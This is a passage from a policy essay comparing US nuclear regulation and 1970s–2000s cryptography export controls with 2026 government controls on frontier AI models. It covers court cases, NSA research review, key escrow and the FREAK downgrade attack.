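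No federal statute explicitly barred states from regulating radiation from reactors. Congress had amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1959 so that states could take over regulation of some less dangerous materials, such as radioisotopes, by agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission. At the hearings, a lawyer for the congressional joint committee asked whether the bill should expressly bar states from licensing reactors. The commission's lawyer thought the boundary was practically impossible to define and preferred to leave the details to the courts.

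The courts took twelve years to settle whether states could regulate reactor safety. In the Eighth Circuit's *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), two of three judges held that Congress had reserved all regulation of reactor safety for the federal government. They relied on the committee's report on the 1959 amendment, the thoroughness of federal licensing and the need for a single standard. They feared that states might be "so overprotective" that they would stunt the industry. The dissenting judge answered that the company could obey both federal and state rules, and that Congress could easily have banned state limits if it had wanted to.

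The majority was probably right about what the committee intended. But its reasoning meant that a commission with a duty to promote reactors would set the maximum level of protection as well as the minimum. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1972 without a full opinion.

States regained some control in other ways. In 1977 Congress let them regulate radioactive air pollution from nuclear plants. A 1976 California law barred new reactors until the federal government approved a method of permanently disposing of their waste. Two utilities challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices said a state could not block construction over safety concerns, but could block it because unsolved waste problems made reactors a bad investment. They accepted California's claim that its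 purpose was economic and declined to look for another motive, partly because a state could refuse new plants one at a time on economic grounds anyway.

California had therefore imposed a stricter limit than the one Minnesota had attempted, and it won because it gave a different reason. A year later the Court also let a jury award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination at a fuel plant. Under preemption, the states lost direct power over safety but kept their power over prices, land use and liability.

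### How ordinary checks returned

Fallout first brought broad public pressure on the programme's secrecy. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists outside the commission then found strontium-90, a product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. The commission insisted that the danger was small, but it could not keep the evidence secret, because anyone with a laboratory could measure the fallout.

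In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Public alarm contributed to the agreement, as did the Cuban missile crisis of the previous year, which had given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to seek one. The treaty still allowed underground testing, and the United States conducted more tests after it than before. Like a release control on AI, the treaty protected the public from some effects of the technology while development continued.

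The courts made a larger change in 1971. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required every federal agency to weigh environmental harm in its decisions. Until then, the commission had denied that it had authority to consider harm unrelated to radiation, such as the effect of a reactor's hot water on a river. The commission took eleven months to write its new rules. They required staff to prepare an environmental statement for each reactor, but the licensing board would ignore the statement unless someone raised the issue.

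Opponents of a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's rules in court. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made a mockery of the law. The court told the commission to consider the environment itself at every important stage, because it could not assume that an opponent with enough money and knowledge would always come forward. The court also rejected the commission's argument that a long transition would prevent delays to power plants the country urgently needed.

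The commission did not appeal, and had to revise its licensing procedure while dozens of reactors were waiting for approval. The ruling did not depend on any change in atomic law. A general statute applied to the commission because it was a federal agency, and a court could enforce that statute because the commission's licences were subject to judicial review.

Congress finished the separation with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and sent weapons and research to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and divided its work among ordinary committees, whose members had less reason to identify with the industry.

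### What stayed exempt

The division helped open civilian reactors to outside scrutiny, but the weapons plants went to the Energy Department, which continued to police itself. A 1976 law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, required federal facilities to follow the same rules as everyone else. The law did not apply to activities under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws were inconsistent, and the department read this as a complete exemption for its weapons plants.

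In May 1983 the Department of Energy admitted that its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Environmental groups sued that September. The department argued that applying waste law to weapons plants would give states power over them that Congress had never intended, and would require the department to disclose restricted data.

The Justice Department's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) concluded in February that the law, including its permit requirements, generally applied to weapons plants. Officials could claim an exception only for a particular requirement, such as one that would disclose restricted data or prevent a plant from doing its authorized work. States could not use such a requirement to shut a plant down. Two months later, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal judge in Tennessee also held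 that the law covered the Y-12 plant.

This was a sensible way to deal with a claim of national security, because it made officials identify the rule that endangered a secret. The department had used the secret to avoid all the rules. Even after the ruling, it did not fully comply. In *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991), the federal district court in Colorado found that the Rocky Flats weapons plant was still storing some of its waste without a permit. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of the waste law. Congress reversed that result in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, although it gave the department three more years before states could impose fines for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

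The longest-lasting control is the rule that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created. The 1954 act kept the category for this information, called restricted data, and it is still in force. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had used public sources. Officials dropped the case when other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the government can censor what a private citizen works out independently. Wellerstein thinks the category is probably unconstitutional, and says officials mostly avoid the problem by treating it as one more classification label.

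### Measuring the delay

The table shows how long after 1946 each part of the system changed. This count can mislead because some of the laws that courts later applied did not exist in 1946, so the last column uses another starting point where there is one.

| Change | Year | Years after 1946 | From another starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may own reactors under licence | 1954 | 8 | |
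| Treaty ends atmospheric tests | 1963 | 17 | 9 years after the Bikini fallout |
| Court requires full environmental review of reactors | 1971 | 25 | About 18 months after the environmental law took effect |
| Congress separates regulation from promotion | 1974 | 28 | 20 years after the 1954 act combined them |
| Congress abolishes the joint committee | 1977 | 31 | |
| Court applies waste law to a weapons plant | 1984 | 38 | 8 years after the waste law |
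| States may fine weapons plants | 1992 | 46 | 16 years after the waste law |
| Restricted data ends | Not by 2026 | 80 so far | |

Once there was a general environmental statute and a licence people could challenge, a court took only about eighteen months to apply the statute to reactor licensing. Applying a comparable statute to weapons plants took much longer, because they had no public licensing hearings and the department could say the details were secret.

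The record is evidence that control taken for security reasons can return to civilian politics, but each change needed someone outside the programme with both information and a way to act on it, such as a scientist measuring radioactivity in milk or a neighbour at a licensing hearing. The timing was also partly luck. Environmental politics transformed the regulation of many American industries around 1970, and without it the commission might have kept its old procedures for much longer.

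### How well the comparison fits AI

The most obvious difference between nuclear technology and AI is ownership. In 1946 the government owned nuclear technology, and the dispute was over which officials would run it. Private companies own today's frontier models, so AI is closer to nuclear power after 1954. Companies and their customers can sue, as Anthropic and Legion LegalTech did within days or weeks of the government's action, and a dispute over a widely used product is hard to hide. This should speed the return to ordinary politics. A government project like the one the USCC recommended would remove much of that advantage by putting the most capable models inside the state.

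Private ownership has its own risk, as the 1954 act shows. Officials who believed the country was in a race had to persuade reluctant companies to invest, and became unwilling to burden them. AI companies don't need persuading to invest, but an agency that had to both help them beat China and judge their safety would face the same conflict.

States are in a stronger legal position to regulate AI now than they were to regulate nuclear power in 1971. The Eighth Circuit could infer preemption from a detailed federal licensing system, but Congress has created no such system for frontier models, so a court would have much less reason to find that existing state AI laws intrude on a federal field. If Congress did take over the regulation of catastrophic risk, the California case suggests that a state could still refuse a data centre because of its demand for electricity.

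Nuclear technology was also easier to divide into civilian and military uses. Ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, so Congress could open power stations to public hearings without doing the same for weapons plants. A frontier model has no such boundary, because the same weights can help a programmer find a flaw and an attacker exploit it. A government that treats the dangerous use as a security matter may also take control of the civilian use, as happened to Fable 5.

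Uranium is scarce and bulky, and enriching it takes a large plant, so Lilienthal's group could imagine controlling the material while publishing most of the science. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, and no inspector can count the copies. Secrecy, the part of the nuclear system that lasted longest, therefore matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. But training a frontier model still takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count. The nuclear precedent is more useful for development controls, which can work through chips and data centres, than for release controls on weights that have already spread.

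A law that made dangerous AI knowledge secret from its creation would fit the industry badly. Wellerstein explains that the drafters of the 1946 clause gave no thought to secrets that private citizens might produce, because the government had a monopoly. AI companies produce almost all the sensitive knowledge in their field, so such a law would apply mostly to people outside government who have a right to free speech.

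The comparison's biggest weakness is that AI changes much faster than reactors did. Congress took 20 years to separate the duties it had combined in 1954, and the reactors the commission licensed near the end of that period still worked on the same principles as the first ones. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July 2026 and was withholding a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, by the end of September. Even applying environmental law to reactors took eighteen months, which would span several generations of AI models. If AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, a check that arrived as late as *Calvert Cliffs* might apply only to systems that no longer mattered.

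## Cryptography: how export controls were imposed and relaxed

Encryption software resembles AI more than a nuclear reactor does. Private researchers and companies write most of it, it has many civilian uses, and anyone with a copy can make another. From the 1970s to 2000, the US government restricted it in the name of national security. In this case, security framing led to a civilian limit rather than removing one, and legislators, judges and companies spent years trying to loosen it.

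### Why key length matters

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The simplest attack is to try every key. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same speed, those machines would need more than 10²³ years to try every 128-bit key.

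Web browsers have also long used a method called RSA to agree on a key with a site they have never contacted. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. Finding them, called factoring, is much easier than trying every value, so RSA keys have to be longer than keys that can be broken only by trying every value. Researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, after months of computing.

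A government that caps key length decides who can read encrypted traffic. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted exported encryption products to be weak enough for it to break.

### Secrecy orders and warnings to researchers

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at its coming symposium might violate arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the institute went ahead, but that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. Meyer had no authority to threaten anyone, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his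 own initiative.

The government did have authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency considers its disclosure harmful to national security. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the office told him that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order included no reason, end date or route of appeal. Some inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

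Both cases reached the newspapers, and the government lifted the secrecy orders within months. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in print. Although his reviewers disagreed, he had approved the scrambler order himself because he thought officials should "err on the side of national security". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

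The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In 1980 it objected to National Science Foundation proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman didn't want the NSA's money. The foundation paid for his work, but required him in the award letter to withhold for up to 60 days any result that might need classification, while officials reviewed it.

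The legal basis for restraining publication was weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. That advice was not binding (Pierce 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). Inman wanted a power like the Atomic Energy Commission's over nuclear secrets. The House committee found no evidence that private ideas in cryptography were "born classified", but warned that they might acquire that status if Congress did not intervene.

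### The voluntary review of research papers

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened a study group of nine people, one of them the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected compulsory review of papers before publication. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system in which authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director, but did not have to accept the result.

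Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought a voluntary system might be a first step towards a compulsory one.

Accounts of how well the system worked conflict. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted to the NSA by 1982. The agency found security problems in only two, and settled both with the authors. Pierce repeats another writer's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is a considerable share. However, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already routinely sent the NSA all of its cryptography papers, so the total may reflect that practice more than general enthusiasm.

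Pierce also compares earlier attempts at voluntary censorship. Journalists in the Second World War mostly complied with a narrow published code that listed the kinds of military information to withhold, but business people in the 1950s mostly ignored a vaguer request not to send unclassified "strategic" data abroad. If the journalists complied because their code was clearer, the secrecy of the 2026 framework for reviewing AI models is a practical weakness as well as a democratic one.

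### The Computer Security Act and the 1989 memorandum

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all government information systems, including civilian ones. An NSA official later wrote in a memorandum, quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

Congress reversed this with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for writing the security standards for sensitive but unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA where appropriate. Only the president could overrule a standard, and he had to notify two committees of Congress if he did.

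Fourteen months after the act became law, the heads of the two agencies signed a memorandum on how to carry it out. They set up a working group with three members from each agency to review technical matters before the public saw them. A disputed matter could not proceed until it was resolved. If the agencies couldn't settle it within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council.

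The NSA could thus delay a civilian standard before NIST had issued anything for the president to overrule, and so without notice to Congress. Socolar (1989) raised this problem in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, on behalf of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. NIST replied that the clause covered only new research projects. Socolar answered that the NSA could cause significant delay even under that reading, and concluded that the agency kept "an influence the act was designed to diminish".

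Later events justified the worry. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, and cryptographers soon suspected that it contained a back door. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion.

An agreement between two agencies had therefore undone much of what Congress passed in the 1987 act. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models gives NIST an even smaller role, although in this case no similar statute assigns a civilian agency to choose which models are covered.

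### Munitions, 40-bit keys and the Clipper chip

Until the end of 1996 most encryption was on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, and a company needed a State Department licence to export it. The rules also covered deemed exports, so a talk to foreigners at a conference inside the United States could need a licence. In 1982 officials forced the withdrawal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optics meeting in San Diego by threatening to enforce these rules.

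The export rules were poorly suited to software. In 1994 officials decided that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that a computer disk containing the same programs was a defence article.

From 1992 the US government quickly approved exports of mass-market programs with keys of 40 bits or fewer. The matching limit for RSA keys was 512 bits. These limits applied only to exports, so they were closer to release controls than to development controls, and Americans could still write and use strong encryption within the country. But companies dislike maintaining two versions of a product, so many Americans ended up with the weaker encryption.

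In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong secret cipher designed by the NSA. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies that would release their halves to investigators with legal authority. The White House called this "a voluntary program" (quoted in ACM, 1994). Few private customers wanted a telephone to which the government held the key, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could block the government's access and still use the encryption.

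After officials gave up on the chip, they continued to pursue key escrow. In July 1996 Vice President Al Gore said that looser export controls depended on the industry accepting such a system, in which users leave copies of their keys with trusted third parties (American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*). The administration was offering export permission in return for a surveillance measure that Congress had not passed. This is a precedent for Conner's fear that officials will attach demands to the release of an AI model, although the Clinton administration made its demand in public.

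### How the controls came off

An independent study that Congress requested from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, advised the government to promote wide use of encryption (*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). Its recommendations, posted to a mailing list in *NRC Cryptography Report* (Gilmore, 1996), included open public discussion of the policy and export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Most of the panel's sixteen members had received classified briefings, yet the panel concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified information. That conclusion was a strong reply to officials who had said for years that they could not explain the danger.

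In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the Munitions List and put it under the Commerce Department. But his order still declared that exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that court review of foreign supply would expose secrets. Companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key recovery for the authorities into their products.

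Several members of Congress wanted to loosen the export controls further. Senator Conrad Burns introduced the Pro-CODE bill in 1996 to free most encryption exports, and by 1999 more than half the House had cosponsored a similar bill, the SAFE Act. Neither bill became law. Some legislators wanted more control, and in 1997 the House intelligence committee rewrote the SAFE Act to require police access to encrypted messages inside the United States as well.

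Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a Berkeley graduate student, brought the best-known court challenge. He argued that source code is a language in which programmers express ideas, and that requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint on speech. His case was less conclusive than people often suggest when they cite it as a final victory.

| Date | What happened |
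|---|---|
| June 1992 | Bernstein submits Snuffle to the State Department, which classes it as a munition |
| 1995 | He sues |
| 1996 and 1997 | A federal trial judge rules for him, first on the State Department's rules and then on the Commerce Department's |
| 6 May 1999 | A Ninth Circuit panel agrees by two votes to one |
| 30 September 1999 | The court orders a rehearing before a larger panel and withdraws the May opinion |
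| January 2000 | The government issues looser rules; the rehearing never takes place and the case returns to the trial court |
| 15 October 2003 | The judge dismisses the case |

McCullagh (2003) reported that Bernstein's case was dismissed after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce parts of the remaining rules. Bernstein could publish, but the case produced no binding appellate decision.

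Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, challenged the export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs for his students. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court didn't strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the revised rules. It also noted that national security interests could still outweigh the interest in speech.

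*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration's new rules, took effect on 14 January. Companies could now export encryption with keys of any length to private customers almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. They could also sell widely available retail products to governments. Anyone could post open-source code online after telling the bureau where to find it. Sales of other products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the embargo on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

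A company could generally begin selling to private customers 30 days after it filed a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. De Mooy proposes a much like automatic release for frontier models. American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees without a review. The June 2026 letter forbade Anthropic to do the same with its models.

### Why the government gave way

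Encryption available abroad had been undermining the controls for years. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP appeared in 1991 and was soon in use around the world. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had listed about 800 foreign encryption products. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the American company RSA Security hired developers abroad because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

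But foreign supply alone can't explain when the controls were relaxed. PGP was already available abroad when the government pursued the Clipper plan, and Clinton's 1996 order rejected foreign availability as a reason to relax controls. Someone also had to hold officials accountable for a policy that no longer worked.

By the late 1990s, industry had the means to press for looser controls. American exports of encryption devices were worth only $1.8 million in 1979, according to Pierce, so researchers had few commercial allies in the first dispute. Twenty years later, every company that wanted to sell software or take payments online had an interest in the rules. The government made its early concessions to banks, health companies and online merchants, which suggests it was responding to commercial pressure. The 2000 rule promised that American exporters would not lose out if the European Union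 freed its own trade, and a second rule that October eased sales to the EU and eight other countries.

It is harder to measure how much the courts contributed to the relaxation, which the White House announced on 16 September 1999, four months after Bernstein won before the Ninth Circuit panel. That ruling threatened controls well beyond those on Snuffle, his encryption program. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel had also held that judges could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of easing its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down.

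The controls were probably relaxed for all of these reasons. Free software and foreign products made them less useful, the growth of online commerce raised their economic cost, and the prospect of losing in court or in Congress gave the administration a reason to relax them on its own terms.

### The FREAK flaw

Software support for the weakened encryption outlasted the policy that required it. When Netscape designed the web's security protocol in the 1990s, it included "export-grade" options so that American browsers with strong encryption and exported browsers with weak encryption could connect to the same sites. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) notes that a later version of the protocol explicitly dropped these options, but mainstream software continued to support them.

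On 3 March 2015 members of that team and others disclosed an attack they called FREAK. It works in four steps:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker who controls the connection, perhaps through a public wireless network, changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The site replies with a 512-bit key, and a bug in the browser makes it accept the key.
4. The attacker factors the key, and can then read and alter everything the two sides exchange.

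By 2015, factoring a 512-bit key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. That was too slow to attack a single visit as it happened, but many servers created one export key when they started and kept using it. An attacker who factored that key could break every vulnerable connection until the server restarted.

| Servers accepting export-grade RSA | 3 March 2015 | Later scan |
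|---|---|---|
| Sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers offering encrypted web connections | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| The million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

These figures come from Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). The first row represents about five million sites, mostly on content networks such as Akamai that serve pages for other organisations. The sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA. Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues announced Logjam, an attack on a different export-grade option that 8.4% of the top million domains still accepted.

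The percentages cover all sites that would accept a weak key, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Programmers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old options. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and the officials who made those rules in the 1990s could not have taken this risk into account.

Similar harm could arise in AI if a government made companies build in a means of access or a remote shut-off. Thieves might find it, and engineers might leave it in place long after the law changed.

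### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists several similarities between AI and cryptography. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. The paper therefore suggests that governments might try similar controls on AI, and it presents cryptography mainly as a warning.

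According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that governments should control chips rather than downloadable model weights, because the weights are more like encryption than centrifuges.

That lesson applies to open-weight models, but much less to Fable 5. PGP users needed their own copy of the program, whereas Anthropic's customers send their questions to a server that the company can switch off. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This is the foreign supply argument again, and its strength depends on how good the alternatives are. A competent student could write strong encryption from a textbook, but training a rival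 to a frontier model takes many advanced chips. A control on an American model can therefore slightly delay foreign access to comparable capabilities, which a control on PGP could not do.

The harm that unrestricted release might do also differs. Strong encryption helps criminals and foreign governments hide messages from police and spies, but it doesn't break into computers. Most people are safer for having it, and FREAK exposed them to attack because encryption had been deliberately weakened. A model that can exploit software flaws may hurt people who have never used it. Restricting the model could protect them, though it would also take a tool from those who repair the flaws. The good results of relaxing encryption controls are therefore weak evidence that releasing every AI model without restriction would turn out well.

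The two voluntary reviews are easier to compare:

| | Cryptography papers, from 1981 | Frontier models, from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The NSA, after consulting technical societies | The NSA's director, using a classified benchmark |
| Published procedure | Yes | Only an outline in the order |
| If the author or developer disagrees | A five-member committee gives an opinion | The order creates no right to sue |
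| Power in the background | Arms export rules of doubtful constitutionality | Export law, which the government used ten days later |

Wallerstein gave three reasons why the NSA's review of cryptography papers might not work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, the NSA understood the subject thoroughly, and few papers caused problems. Frontier AI is similar in the first two respects, since few companies can train such models and the NSA is competent to judge hacking ability. It probably differs in the third, because almost every new frontier model is better at hacking than the last, so the agency may object far more often than it did to papers. A company also has far more money at stake than a professor had.

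Cryptography shows that security framing does not always loosen rules. Officials who saw encryption as a threat imposed export controls on it and kept them for decades. They later relaxed the controls in response to the argument that these were driving business to foreign companies, which is much like the argument AI companies now make against state laws.

The case only partly supports the second view. Security law did impose a binding restraint without a new act of Congress, but its purpose was to preserve the NSA's access to other people's messages, and it left the public's own messages less secure. People who want security agencies to restrain AI may find that the agencies fear different things than the public does.

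The third view fits best. Presidents and their officials imposed the controls, moved them between departments, used them in bargaining and relaxed them more than twenty-two years after Meyer's letter. Outside pressure made them act, but Congress never passed a law limiting their power, and no appeals court ruling that limited it remained in force. The Commerce Department kept its export regulations and cited them in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.
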